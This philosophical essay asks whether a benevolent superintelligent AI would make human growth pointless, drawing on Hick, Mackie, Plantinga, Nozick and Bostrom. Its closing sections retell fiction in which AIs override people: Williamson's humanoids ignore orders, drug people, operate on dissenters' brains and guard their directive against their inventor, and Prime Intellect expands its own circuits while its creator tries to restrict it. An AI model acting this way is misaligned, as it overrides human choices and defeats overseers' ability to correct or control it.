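# Would a Benevolent, All-Powerful AI Make Human Growth Pointless?

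## The argument and three ways to resist it

Human growth is the learning, practice, maturing or struggle that makes a person or a society more capable or wiser. Theologians, novelists and philosophers have asked whether it would keep its value if some power were able and willing to give people everything that growth leads to. That power is usually God or a perfected state in older versions of the question, and an artificial intelligence in recent ones. Elon Musk gave the popular version in an interview with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, when he wondered how people would find meaning alongside "a magic genie that can do everything you want". Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, quotes the remark and places Musk's worry, about a world in which people have hardly anything they need to do, at the far end of a range. Nearer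 worries are about jobs and the chances to achieve or strive that jobs provide.

Some critics already see growth at risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports the fear of Gregory Conti, a colleague of the essay's author, that AI will destroy the achievements through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. The author grants that AI may blunt lazy minds and hopes that it will spur ambitious ones. That is a dispute about whether people will go on developing. Whether their development would be worth anything, if a kind and far abler machine could supply the same results, is a separate question, and it fits into a short argument:

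1. The AI can produce every result that growth produces, faster and better.
2. Being benevolent, it will do so.
3. Growth is valuable only for its results.

Therefore growth loses its value.

An AI this good is an idealisation, but there is a reason to accept it. Yao (2026) points out in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that if the case for learning rests only on the mistakes of present systems, every technical improvement weakens it.

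"Results" here includes changes in people as well as in the world, so knowing Greek and having a patient temperament both count. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. He then added a transformation machine, which turns its users into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and a result machine, which brings about anything in the world that they would have brought about. An AI that satisfied premise 1 would combine the transformation machine and the result machine.

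The argument also depends on an unstated and questionable assumption, that a means loses its value once something else secures the end. Suppose a swimmer saves a child whom a second swimmer would have reached a moment later. Few people would call the rescue worthless, although the child would have lived either way. But the AI in premise 1 is "faster", which puts people in the second swimmer's position. Someone who trains for fifteen years to cure a disease, and then finds the cure already in every pharmacy, has not caused the cure.

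### A benevolent AI without limits

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Sparrow 2023, *Friendly AI will still be our master*). Great intellect implies neither kindness nor strength, so the argument assumes both. "Unlimited" means that the AI's strength and knowledge can grow as far as any agent's could. "Benevolent" means that it wants people's lives to go well and acts accordingly. A benevolent AI need not obey every request.

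The nearest existing model for a benevolent, all-powerful AI is God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes him, and Luck (2024) applies this model to AI in *Freedom, AI and God*. Swinburne's God is omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. His goodness follows from the last two, because he knows which action is best and no irrational influence pulls him away from it. This inference is hard to apply to a machine, so an AI's benevolence has to be a separate assumption. If good motives came automatically with enough intelligence, nobody would need to worry about how to keep such a machine sympathetic to people, which Sparrow calls the "Friendly AI problem".

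Even this agent would face limits of logic, knowledge and morality. It could not make a contradiction true, such as that someone practised for ten years when she never did. It could not know what no amount of data or intelligence would reveal, which may include a free choice that nobody has yet made. It could not do certain things while remaining good, such as tormenting a child to teach it patience. These limits are intrinsic, whereas a shortage of power, such as too little energy or too slow a computer, disappears as the agent grows stronger. Philosophers of religion dispute how far the intrinsic limits reach. Luck mentions the questions of whether omnipotence extends to the impossible, whether God's knowledge of the future leaves room for free will, and whether perfect goodness is compatible with avoidable evils.

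### Learning the violin and having the skill installed

Premise 3 depends on the distinction between instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains the difference through a chain of questions. We can ask why it is good to help people in need, then why the answer to that is good, and so on. At some point the only reply left is that something "just is" good, and that thing has final value.

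Suppose a woman wants to play the violin. She can take lessons for ten years, or the AI can edit her brain overnight so that she wakes with the ear, hands and repertoire the lessons would have given her. She should choose the edit, and has nothing to regret, if the ten years would have had only instrumental value. But if they would also have had final value, she has missed something good by skipping them, even though her playing sounds the same.

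*The Experience Machine*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page on Nozick, presents a similar choice. Students imagine using the transformation machine to become a talented doctor, the result machine to get a cure for the common cold, and then the experience machine to experience discovering the cure through their own research. Many people will say this isn't worth as much as training and finding the cure, which is some evidence that the training has final value. The evidence is weak, because everyone who has this intuition grew up in a world where practice was the only route to skill, and they could easily keep respecting practice out of habit after that reason for it is gone.

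Final value can also depend on a thing's circumstances. The Stanford entry gives two examples. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher, suggests that the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake because of its history. Practice could be like the pen. Two violinists with identical abilities might differ in value because only one of them practiced for ten years. Christine Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people value for its own sake, but only if it is useful. If growth is like the pan, denying premise 3 will not save its value, because growth would have final value only until the AI made it useless.

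### What "pointless" can mean

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, uses "post-instrumental" for a condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. This deep redundancy extends even to study. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, writes that brain editing would make learning pointless by adding knowledge and skills directly. "Pointless" has at least four meanings, and the argument reaches them at different stages.

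An activity is pointless in the weakest sense if it is unnecessary, meaning that people could get the same result without it. Climbing Everest is already unnecessary in this sense. Scott Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* that a helicopter can take people to the summit, and that climbers do not care. Premise 1 implies only that all growth would be unnecessary in this sense.

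An activity has no effect if the outcome would be the same whether or not anyone did it. The climb does have an effect, since a climber who stays at home does not reach the summit. Effort loses its effect only when premise 2 is added to premise 1 and the AI delivers every result unasked. The philosopher John Danaher calls this the severance problem. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarizes it as automation cutting the connection between human effort and the world's improvement. Danaher had argued earlier, in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, that the danger to meaning is greatest if automation spreads beyond the economy, and that people could contain it. Hauskeller (2017), discussing Danaher's work, also doubts that the severance is inevitable.

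The further claim that growth would be worthless follows only with premise 3. A game of chess between friends may change nothing outside the room and still be worth playing.

Lastly, people may feel that what they do is worthless. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, whom Scripter quotes, predicts "a crushing feeling of futility" among workers who watch machines outperform them at skills they spent their lives mastering. The three premises neither imply this feeling nor rule it out. People could also be wrong about the worth of what they do, in either direction. Alexander notes that Bostrom's utopians could stimulate their brains to feel as much meaning as they liked, so the remaining worry would be whether the feeling was accurate.

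### Denying a premise

Some results seem impossible to supply from outside, and if even one valuable result of growth is among them, premise 1 is false. The Independent's article on Bostrom's book mentions a child's drawing for its parents. The AI could draw better, but the parents want this child's drawing. Alexander adds religious observance, since a robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur. Nozick's suggestion is broader. All his machines disturbed him by "their living of our lives for us", and he thought that people may want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

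Yao has a more practical candidate. He assumes the AI can carry out any task flawlessly and argues that people would still have to learn to set goals, give and demand reasons, contest decisions, refuse or revise an arrangement, and take part in shared practices. This works for the AI Yao describes because he stipulates that it has no rightful authority to choose purposes or decide who is accountable for the outcome. The superintelligence in premise 1, however, might judge purposes better than any human. People could still insist on judging for themselves, but their case would then rest on who is entitled to decide, not on a limit to what the AI can do.

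A reader could count one objection twice, because the same facts fit two descriptions. "A skill that she earned herself" could mean a result that the AI cannot supply, which contradicts premise 1, or an ordinary skill plus a valuable process, which contradicts premise 3. It helps to use the first description only when the finished product is what matters and it needs a certain history, as a drawing or a tested character might, and the second only when the activity would be worth doing whatever came of it.

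Those who reject premise 2 expect a benevolent power to hold back. Luck thinks a good superior would give people as much freedom as possible and interfere only where that was right. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly. Alexander likes Bostrom's passing idea of zones where the AI's help is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. But he notes that the climber may change her mind on the way down and beg for rescue, so somebody must decide beforehand whether the AI will save her.

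This denial depends partly on the others. If a benevolent power could supply every result of growth, and growth had no value apart from its results, then growth would give it no reason to leave people ignorant or ill. So anyone who says that the AI would hold back for the sake of growth must reject premise 1 or premise 3. Someone could accept both premises, though, and say that the AI would hold back out of respect for people's freedom, whatever they do with it.

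The remaining reply is that growth has final value, which contradicts premise 3 directly and holds however capable the AI becomes. The difficulty is deciding how much that value counts against other goods. Ten years of violin practice may be good for their own sake and still not be worth ten years without music. Someone who would leave a disease uncured so that researchers could have the satisfaction of curing it must believe that growth has a great deal of final value. Hammerton makes a related complaint about Bostrom, who suggests that the pleasures of utopia might make up for a loss of meaning but doesn't defend any account of how to weigh the two.

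### Growth by permission

If the AI does hold back, people will study, fail and mature much as they do now, but only because something stronger lets them. Sparrow thinks this alone would be disastrous. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, on which one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the slave as the model of unfreedom, however much latitude the master allows. A government does not dominate its citizens if they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow likens people living under even a benevolent one to the pets of kind owners.

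One might object that the AI's goodness is a limit that makes arbitrary interference impossible. Sparrow replies that freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against human interests, presumably because it could never want to. He doubts that anyone could build that restriction into a superintelligence, and he wonders whether something with such fixed desires would still be an agent. Luck finds the second doubt weak because most readers are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

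Luck mainly replies that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God, so anyone who accepts it should hope that God does not exist. He would rather give up the assumption that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI could stop the attack only if it had the power to overrule people. He argues that a future with such an AI would be better, even though people would be less free. He also compares the AI to parents, who rightly dominate their children.

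The alien example shows that domination can be worth accepting. The comparison with parents is less helpful, and Luck concedes that what is permissible towards children may not be permissible towards adults. Parents also expect their authority to end, and much of what they do for a child prepares for that day. Under a permanent superintelligence, that day would never come. This hardly affects the violinist, whose ten years of practice are the same whoever permits them, but it matters a good deal to a people learning to govern itself, because they must learn, among other things, to answer for their decisions when no one wiser can step in.

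### Which premise each case tests

John Hick's theology tests premise 1. Hick held that good character has to come from a free response to real difficulty, a process he called soul-making. If he was right, not even God could create good character ready-made. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, tests the same premise as it applies to knowledge, because an AI would work out what people would want if they had matured further, without waiting for them to mature. Stanisław Lem's story of a perfect civilisation that refuses to help bears on premise 2, as does another of Yudkowsky's proposals, that an AI set background rules for everyone and then withdraw. Aldous Huxley, Jack Williamson and Roger Williams explored what follows when premise 2 is true, in fiction about powers that do not hold back. Bernard Suits challenged premise 3 with a utopia where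 people have nothing left to do except play games. Chess, mathematics and classrooms provide evidence on premise 3, since people go on learning there even though machines already outperform most or all of them. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels also test premise 3, and they raise the problem of permission, because their human characters live among far greater minds. In Bostrom's solved world, premises 1 and 2 are close to given, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3.

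## Hick's defence of a world with hardship in it

Theologians have long had to explain why a God who could give people everything good leaves them to struggle for it. They usually treat this as part of the problem of evil, which Hick (1963), in *The Problem of Evil*, states as a dilemma: a perfectly loving God must wish to abolish evil, and an all-powerful God must be able to, yet evil exists. A theodicy is an attempt to show that God is justified despite that evil. Swinburne, in *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, asks a question closer to the one about growth: if God has supremely good purposes for people's future, why can't they have the benefits now?

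John Hick, an English philosopher of religion, replied in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) that the benefit God intends is a certain kind of person, and that not even God can make such a person instantly. If Hick is right, premise 1 is false.

### Why God would make people unfinished

In the Christian tradition that goes back to Augustine, God created human beings innocent and they fell. Hick preferred the view of Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, who thought that God made people in his "image", as free and responsible creatures, but left them to grow into his "likeness" through their own choices. In a 2010 preface, included in the book's Portuguese translation, *O mal e o Deus do amor* (2018), Hick fits evolution into this picture by arguing that people began as immature creatures and that their perfection lies in the future, not in a lost past. The phrase "soul-making" comes from a letter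 that the poet John Keats wrote in April 1819, according to RE:quest's *The Vale of Soul making* (2022).

Hemmingsen (2019), in *Soul-making and social progress*, finds two explanations in Hick for why a God who wants mature people would start with immature ones. One is that people created in God's direct presence would be too overwhelmed to come to love him freely, so God keeps an "epistemic distance" and lets the world look as though it might have no creator. RE:quest adds that people who were certain God existed would behave well from fear of punishment. The same worry applies to any guiding power that watches people and punishes them.

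Epistemic distance doesn't explain why people are morally immature, since God could have put morally perfect people at the same distance. Hick accepts that such people could be free, able to sin but never doing so. He thinks God wanted something else because virtue that a person builds through right decisions, under temptation and with other options open, is intrinsically more valuable than virtue she had from the start. Hick calls this a basic value judgement and says that no argument can establish it.

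If God wants people to earn their virtue, they need real choices with real consequences, including bad ones. Hick complains that sceptics picture God as a man building a cage for a pet, who would naturally make it as comfortable as he could, but that aim makes sense only if the occupant has no need to develop further.

### A paradise where nothing can go wrong

Hick supports this with a thought experiment in which nobody could ever suffer. A murderer's knife would turn to paper and his bullets to air. If a thief robbed a bank of a million dollars, another million would appear in the safe without causing inflation. Fraud and treason would do society no damage, and a child who fell from a height would float to the ground. Nobody would need to work, because idleness could do no harm.

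All this would require an exception to the laws of nature whenever someone was about to get hurt. Gravity would operate at some times and not at others, and the same object would be hard or soft as safety required. Hick concludes that there could be no sciences, because nature would have no stable structure to investigate, and that people would drift through life as if in a dream. Prudence would disappear, along with the need to learn how the world works. Courage and fortitude would have no point without danger or difficulty. People could not even form the ideas of generosity, kindness and unselfishness, because nobody would ever need anything. Hick also thinks that no action would be wrong, since harming someone is part of what "wrong" means. He judges that this would be "the worst of all possible worlds" for making souls.

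Part of Hick's argument goes too far. A net saves a climber without suspending gravity, so people in a world full of nets could still do physics. They could also still do wrong. A man who stabs his neighbour with a knife that turns to paper has tried to kill him, and a woman who secretly reads her husband's letters has wronged him even if he never finds out or suffers for it. Hick could reply that people who had never seen anyone hurt wouldn't form murderous intentions. That is plausible for murder but much less so for prying. His argument is stronger for courage, because nobody can show courage by risking a fall that always ends in floating.

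Hick concludes only that a world fit for growth must have dependable laws and some real dangers and obstacles. If it lacked our dangers and obstacles, it would need others. He doesn't claim that each pain does some good. The need for dependable laws comes up again in Yudkowsky's proposal for background rules.

### Mackie's regress

Hick was writing partly in answer to the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955) that the standard solutions to the problem of evil all implicitly give up either God's power or his goodness.

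People ordinarily think of hardship as a means to good character. They need means because causal laws give them no other way to reach their ends, but theists don't normally think that causal laws constrain God. So a defence of hardship needs a logical connection between hardship and the good. Sympathy for a grieving friend meets this requirement because it can't exist without the friend's grief. Patience acquired through years of frustration doesn't obviously meet it, because the patience is distinct from the years that produced it. A superintelligence, unlike Mackie's God, can't change causal laws. But it could look for another way to cause patience, such as editing the brain, and premise 1 assumes that it would find one.

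Mackie then considers goods that do contain evils. He calls pain and misery first-order evils, and pleasure and happiness first-order goods. Sympathy, heroism and the gradual defeat of disease are second-order goods, which logically require some first-order evil. A theist can say that they matter more than happiness and are worth the misery they involve. Mackie sees three problems with this:

- Benevolence may be good only as a means to happiness, in which case it would be absurd to keep people miserable so that others can be benevolent. This is premise 3 applied to virtue. Mackie doesn't press it, because a theist can plausibly deny it.
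- A God who promotes second-order goods isn't trying to minimise suffering, so he isn't benevolent in the ordinary sense.
- There are second-order evils too, such as cruelty, callousness and cowardice. If the second order is what matters most, a good God would get rid of cruelty before anything else, and he plainly hasn't.

Mackie thinks the last of these objections is fatal. If the theist says cruelty is necessary for some third-order good, they will then have third-order evils to explain, and so on forever.

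Theists usually stop the regress with free will. They say that freedom is the third-order good and that people are to blame when they use it to be cruel. Mackie replies that if someone can freely choose well once, there is no contradiction in her freely choosing well every time, and he asks why God didn't make only people who would. He thinks it doesn't help to say that freedom requires some wrong choices, because that makes freedom a kind of randomness, and it is hard to see what would be valuable about random choices.

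Hick answers that such people would be free in relation to one another but not in relation to God. They would be like a patient who carries out a hypnotist's suggestions while feeling free. The comparison works well for love, since a hypnotist who makes a patient adore him has gained very little. It works less well for honesty, because parents also set out to shape a child's character, and few people would call a well-brought-up adult her parents' puppet. Hick seems to recognise this when he concedes that a perfect being could be both free and sinless. His case against ready-made virtue, unlike his case against ready-made love of God, then rests on the claim that earned virtue is worth more.

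### Plantinga's free will defence

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga answered Mackie's question differently in 1974. In Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne's account, he starts from the claim that a world of free creatures who do more good than evil is better, other things equal, than a world with no free creatures. God can create free creatures, but he can't cause them to do only what is right, because then they wouldn't be doing it freely.

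So far this only contradicts Mackie. Plantinga's main contribution is to explain how a world can be possible even though God can't create it. Suppose a clerk would take a bribe if someone offered her one and nothing forced her decision. A world in which she freely refuses is possible, since it contains no contradiction. But God can't create that world by leaving her free, because she would take the bribe, and if he makes her refuse, she doesn't refuse freely. Which worlds God can create therefore depends partly on facts about what people would do, and he doesn't choose those facts.

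God could still keep bribes away from this clerk, or create someone more honest. Plantinga replies that, for all anyone can show, every person God could have created would do wrong at least once if left free. He calls this condition transworld depravity. Craig concludes in *#761 The Free Will Defense Once More* that sinless worlds are logically possible but may not be feasible for God to create.

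Plantinga's argument is a "defence" rather than a theodicy, so the standard of proof is low. Adams (1985), in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, explains that Plantinga wants to show only that God and evil are consistent, so the reason he proposes for God to allow evil need only be possible, not plausible. Many philosophers think he succeeded by that standard. Otte, in *Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds*, lists William Rowe, one of the best-known critics of theism, among those who agree that the defence solves the purely logical problem. Alexander Pruss disagrees in *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense*. He accepts Plantinga's assumptions about what free creatures would do, but argues that there are two morally perfect worlds, at least one of which God must be able to create.

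The free will defence is less useful for the question about growth than its reputation suggests. It assumes that a choice is free only if nothing determines it. Anyone who thinks a free choice can have determining causes will side with Mackie, and will have no reason in principle to deny that a powerful enough designer could make people who were both free and reliably good. The defence is also about wrongdoing, so it gives God a reason to tolerate dishonesty but no reason to make honesty hard to learn. Earp, in *God and the problem of evil*, reports Hick's view that a merely possible reason for God to allow evil may not console a doubting believer, who wants a positive one.

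Plantinga and Mackie do agree that a God who gives people real independence gives up some of his power over them, and the same applies to any guiding power. Mackie asks whether an omnipotent being could make something that it can't afterwards control. He compares this to the British parliament, which could pass laws ending its own authority over Australia but could not also keep that authority. Similarly, an AI can't both hand a decision to the people it affects and guarantee that the decision comes out well, if their choice is undetermined.

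### An earned character, ready-made

Hick quotes Thomas Aquinas for the traditional view that omnipotence doesn't extend to contradictions. Giving someone a ready-made character that she has earned seems clearly contradictory, because earning a character means acquiring it through one's own choices over time. The inability to give her one is therefore an intrinsic limit.

This limit is narrow, however. A power that can't supply the history may still be able to supply everything the history leaves behind, including patience, steady nerves, honesty, and even (if it were willing to deceive) memories of hard times. If one firefighter became brave over fifteen years of frightening work, and another became exactly as brave yesterday when the AI adjusted her brain, a family in a burning house would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The limit matters only if the first firefighter's courage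 is better in some way that doesn't affect what she does, as Kagan thought the history of Lincoln's pen might make the pen better.

Many people will value the first firefighter's courage more, perhaps because they give her credit for it rather than because they think the courage itself is any better. The second firefighter's courage might also soon be partly earned. If she could undo the adjustment and decides every morning not to, then after a few years her bravery owes a good deal to her own choices.

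Hemmingsen raises a further difficulty by imagining moral growth as a scale from 0 to 100, on which God could start people at 99 and leave them one step to take for themselves. If that step is enough to make their virtue "earned", God should have started everyone there and spared them nearly all the misery. If it isn't enough, and virtue is worth more the further a person has had to climb, then parents who give their children a good start make the children's eventual virtue less valuable. Hick could set a threshold somewhere in between, but it is hard to see what would justify one place over another. Hemmingsen concludes that the value must lie in the process and not in the finished character, in which case Hick would be objecting to premise 3 rather than premise 1.

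If Hick's value judgement is right, the original argument fails on either reading. That doesn't settle how much struggle a kind power should leave in place, and on that question the 99-point start is a serious problem for him. His argument is about moral character and doesn't claim that earned *skill* is better than installed skill, so someone who accepts all of it could still let the AI teach her the violin overnight.

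### Suffering that does no good

The most common objection to soul-making is that suffering often makes people worse. Hick agrees, saying that calamity sometimes produces patience and sometimes produces resentment, fear and "disintegration of character". He answers that soul-making must continue after death, or it will achieve only "a very partial and fragmentary success". In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, Hick (1966) adds that everyone will eventually reach an unending life with God, whose infinite value outweighs any finite suffering on the way. In his view, the people who suffered most get no larger share of this good, so it isn't compensation, but they will all see that the journey was worthwhile.

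But even an infinite good doesn't justify suffering if people could have reached it with less. Hick needs the suffering to be *necessary*, a requirement that *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) makes explicit when it sets out his reasoning as numbered premises. The philosophers Edward Madden and Peter Hare think he never meets this requirement. According to *A Critique of Hick's Theodicy*, a set of notes on their work, they accuse him of committing an "all or nothing" fallacy by comparing the actual world with a perfect paradise and ignoring everything in between. An AI that can't promise an afterlife has an even weaker defence for allowing hardship, because a person broken by hardship would stay broken unless the AI intervened.

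Other suffering seems to teach nobody anything. In 1979 Rowe described a fawn that is trapped in a forest fire, terribly burned, and left in agony for several days before it dies, without any human ever learning of it. Hick's 1963 essay sets animal pain aside as a "large and intractable problem", but Hick has a general reply about pointless suffering, which Hemmingsen gives in Rowe's words. If everyone knew that people suffered only when they deserved it or when it would improve them, nobody would try to relieve anyone's pain, and one of the main ways of growing would disappear. So a world made for growth has to contain suffering that is useless in itself.

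This argument is ingenious, but it only requires people to believe that some suffering is pointless. They would go on helping each other whether or not that belief was true. Perhaps God won't deceive them, but it is hard to believe that human compassion would have collapsed if dying fawns in remote forests had lost consciousness a little sooner. Some theists, such as Stephen Wykstra, argue instead that people shouldn't expect to see God's reasons. That may be true of an infinite mind. If a benevolent AI gave the same answer about a disease it could cure, however, people would have good grounds to doubt its benevolence.

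Chances to grow are also very unequal. One child dies at a week old, another grows up in a famine, and a third has loving parents and just enough trouble to learn from. Rowe observes that suffering falls on innocent and guilty alike, and on some people so relentlessly that it can only seem destructive. Hick again relies on an afterlife in which everyone's development will be completed. Hemmingsen asks why everyone wasn't born into a juster society, if people there could develop the same virtue with less suffering. Hick's best answer is that a ready-made perfect society would reveal God's involvement and destroy epistemic distance. Hemmingsen replies that God could have steered history towards such a society through well-placed coincidences. Hick's answer wouldn't apply to an AI that everyone already knows about, since it would have no epistemic distance to preserve.

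Hemmingsen mainly objects that Hick's view commits him to opposing social progress. If a world without disease or injustice would stunt its inhabitants, people should stop short of building one. Hick might reply that the effort to build it is what improves us. But people who expected their success to harm their grandchildren could hardly regard the effort as moral.

### Difficulty and suffering

Hemmingsen's charge works only if people would have too little to struggle against without disease and injustice. Hick makes that easy to assume because he lists dangers, problems and obstacles alongside pain, sorrow and defeat as things a soul-making world must contain. Some of these are difficulties, where a task takes effort and a person may fail at it. A long proof is difficult in this sense but need not make anyone miserable. Others are forms of suffering, which is bad for whoever undergoes it.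 Bone cancer, for example, causes great suffering even when the patient has nothing difficult to do.

Many of the virtues Hick wants to protect need only difficulty. Perseverance and diligence need a task that takes a long time to get right, honesty needs something to gain by lying, and generosity needs someone who wants a thing that another person would like to keep. None of these requires cancer or famine. Difficulty can't be fully separated from suffering, since failure hurts, and someone who never minded failing probably wouldn't be trying very hard. But disappointment over something like a failed audition is a very small part of the suffering that raises the problem of evil.

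Courage is a harder case because Hick asks only for the *possibility* of pain, but if that possibility is real, pain will sometimes follow. If 10,000 climbers each run a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, ten will die on average, and a power that prevented every death would also remove the danger. So physical courage does require some actual harm, but not to people who never agreed to the risk. A guiding power could cure every childhood illness and still leave the mountains dangerous for those who choose to climb them. Suits's utopia of games raises the question of whether difficulties people choose are worth as much as those they can't avoid.

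Compassion is the virtue most closely tied to suffering, because nobody can feel it for a person whose life is going well. Yet a compassionate nurse wants her patients to recover. If she turned down a cure for all of them to have more people to care for, we would conclude that she had never been compassionate. It is hard to see how a power that cared about people could keep them ill for the same reason.

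## Huxley, Williamson and Williams on total protection

Hick thought that people would have no way to develop in a painless paradise. Some novelists have imagined life under a power determined to provide such a paradise. In Aldous Huxley's version the power is a human government, in Jack Williamson's it is a race of robots, and in Roger Williams's it is a computer that can rearrange matter at will. All three more or less mean well, and all three drive somebody to despair. The cause could be their strength or a mistaken idea of what is good for people. If it is the mistaken idea, the stories give little reason to fear an equally strong power that understands people better.

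### Mond and the Savage

Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is set in a World State that has ended war, poverty and most disease. The state grows people in bottles, trains them from infancy to like the jobs it has chosen for them, and gives them a drug called soma when they feel upset. John, called the Savage, grew up outside this system on a reservation in New Mexico, reading a volume of Shakespeare. Towards the end of the book, he argues about the World State with Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who run the world.

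Mond argues that people can't be happy without stability, and that stability requires sacrifices. Nobody could write *Othello* about people who have everything they want, and scientific discoveries can upset any settled way of life, so the state suppresses serious art and most research. Shmoop's *Brave New World Chapter 17 Summary* adds religion to the sacrifices. Mond admits that these are real losses. He was a gifted physicist, and he thinks that God probably exists. But he doesn't consider it a loss that people no longer have to work on their characters. In a speech that SparkNotes quotes, he says that calm and patience used to take "years of hard moral training" and now take two or three half-gramme tablets. He regards heroism as a symptom of bad government, because people need heroes only when something has gone wrong.

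The Savage replies that people in London get everything too easily. He tells Mond about a girl whose suitors had to hoe her garden for a morning while flies and mosquitoes bit them. Most of them gave up, and the one who didn't got the girl. Mond finds this charming but says that men in civilised countries can have girls without hoeing for them. He treats the hoeing as a burden to be minimised, while the Savage thinks the effort was part of what made the prize worth having.

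Mond also has a substitute for danger. Once a month the state floods people's bodies with adrenalin, which gives them the physical benefits of fear and rage without the risk. The Savage says he would rather have the risk, and in an exchange reproduced in Shmoop's *Brave New World Freedom and Confinement Quotes* he demands "real danger", along with God, poetry, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, grow old, go hungry and catch typhoid, syphilis and cancer. After a long silence, the Savage says that he claims all of these rights.

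The Savage concedes too much when he accepts Mond's whole list. It combines the difficulties he values with sufferings that nobody needs, and people can have poetry and freedom without typhoid. He accepts it all because Huxley gives him only two alternatives, an insane life in utopia and a primitive one in an Indian village. In a later foreword, Huxley called this the story's most serious defect.

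Mond's argument also has a weak point, because soma makes a person patient only until it wears off, unlike years of moral training. When the Savage throws a hospital's soma ration out of a window, the workers queuing for it riot. The state hasn't really supplied what growth used to, so premise 1 is false in its case, although a more capable power could presumably make the patience last.

Some of the state's cruelties do come from weakness. It stunts most embryos on purpose because it needs people who will be content with dull work, and an AI with good enough machines wouldn't need anyone to do that work. But Mond says his scientists could already make all the world's food in factories. The state keeps a third of the population on the land anyway, for their own good, because he thinks more free time would make them miserable. This policy comes from his beliefs rather than a lack of power.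 He believes contentment is all there is to a good life for ordinary people, and he manufactures people who can't want anything else. He doesn't quite believe this about everyone, though. He sends dissenters to remote islands and tells one of them that exile is a reward, because he'll meet the most interesting people in the world there.

### The humanoids' Prime Directive

Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in Astounding Science Fiction (1947). Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids until small black robots called humanoids arrive in his town and put him out of business. A single brain on a distant planet controls them all and follows one rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." When Underhill says he would prefer to look after himself, a humanoid tells him this is no longer necessary.

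The directive makes no exception for small risks, or for risks that people choose to run. Since nearly everything people do is slightly dangerous, the humanoids forbid nearly everything. They start with driving, then take away the stove, knives and sewing needles of Underhill's wife, Aurora, along with her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Eventually they forbid her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life. They take her son's football and skates. They offer Underhill plastic building blocks because wooden ones are too hard, and they close laboratories because a scientist might make something dangerous. Although the directive also tells them to obey, they largely disregard orders that conflict with guarding people. When Underhill asks for door knobs so that he can get into his own bathroom, a humanoid explains that people have no need to open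 doors.

Underhill's daughter, Gay, wants to be a great musician. The humanoids let her keep her violin and give her better lessons than she had before. She stops playing because she could never be as good as they are, and she tells her father that "it just isn't any use".

The humanoids treat unhappiness as a fault to repair, using drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery on people who can't adjust. Their inventor, Sledge, has been trying to destroy them for decades. He built in a rule that they must leave him alone unless he asks for help, and they respect it as long as he is no threat. When he collapses after his last attempt fails, the humanoid beside him stands still until he agrees to give up his exemption. The humanoids then save his life and remove his memory of having invented them. Underhill visits him in hospital and finds him cheerful. Underhill is terrified, and on the way home he assures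 his driver that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation. Williamson wrote a sequel, *The Humanoids*, in which the robots use a drug called Euphoride that, according to the Libertarian Futurist Society (2007), reduces people to the mental state of childhood.

The humanoids' bans result partly from their limited power. In Hick's paradise, a child who falls from a height floats to the ground, so nobody has to stop her from climbing. The humanoids can't change the laws of nature, so they have to forbid the climb. If they grew more powerful, they could give back the skates and the stove. But more power wouldn't lead them to give Sledge his memory back, because they consider his hatred of the directive an illness. That fault lies in their idea of what is good for people, which includes only safety and cheerfulness.

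Sledge tells Underhill that he tried to rewrite the directive so that people could grow, work, play, and risk their lives if they wanted to. He failed because he had designed the central brain to protect the directive from human meddling, including his own.

### Prime Intellect

Williams's computer has the strength that the humanoids lack. In his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, a programmer named Lawrence builds Prime Intellect to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. The words "through inaction" have little effect while the machine can only talk. Once it discovers how to move and reshape matter at any distance, it has a duty to rescue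 everybody.

In Williams's novel, Prime Intellect starts with Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and dying in a nearby hospital of cancer and an accidental morphine overdose. It squeezes her heart until it beats again, removes the morphine molecule by molecule, and takes out the tumours. Meanwhile Lawrence, its creator, is trying to add restrictions. The machine accepts that altering people or reading their minds without permission is a serious harm. It rejects a rule against changing people's surroundings without permission, because that would conflict with what the First Law is already making it do. It needs more computing power to treat Caroline properly, so it begins to copy its own circuits into blocks of silicon. Lawrence could try the circuit breakers in the basement, but he can't bring himself to do it because he loves the machine.

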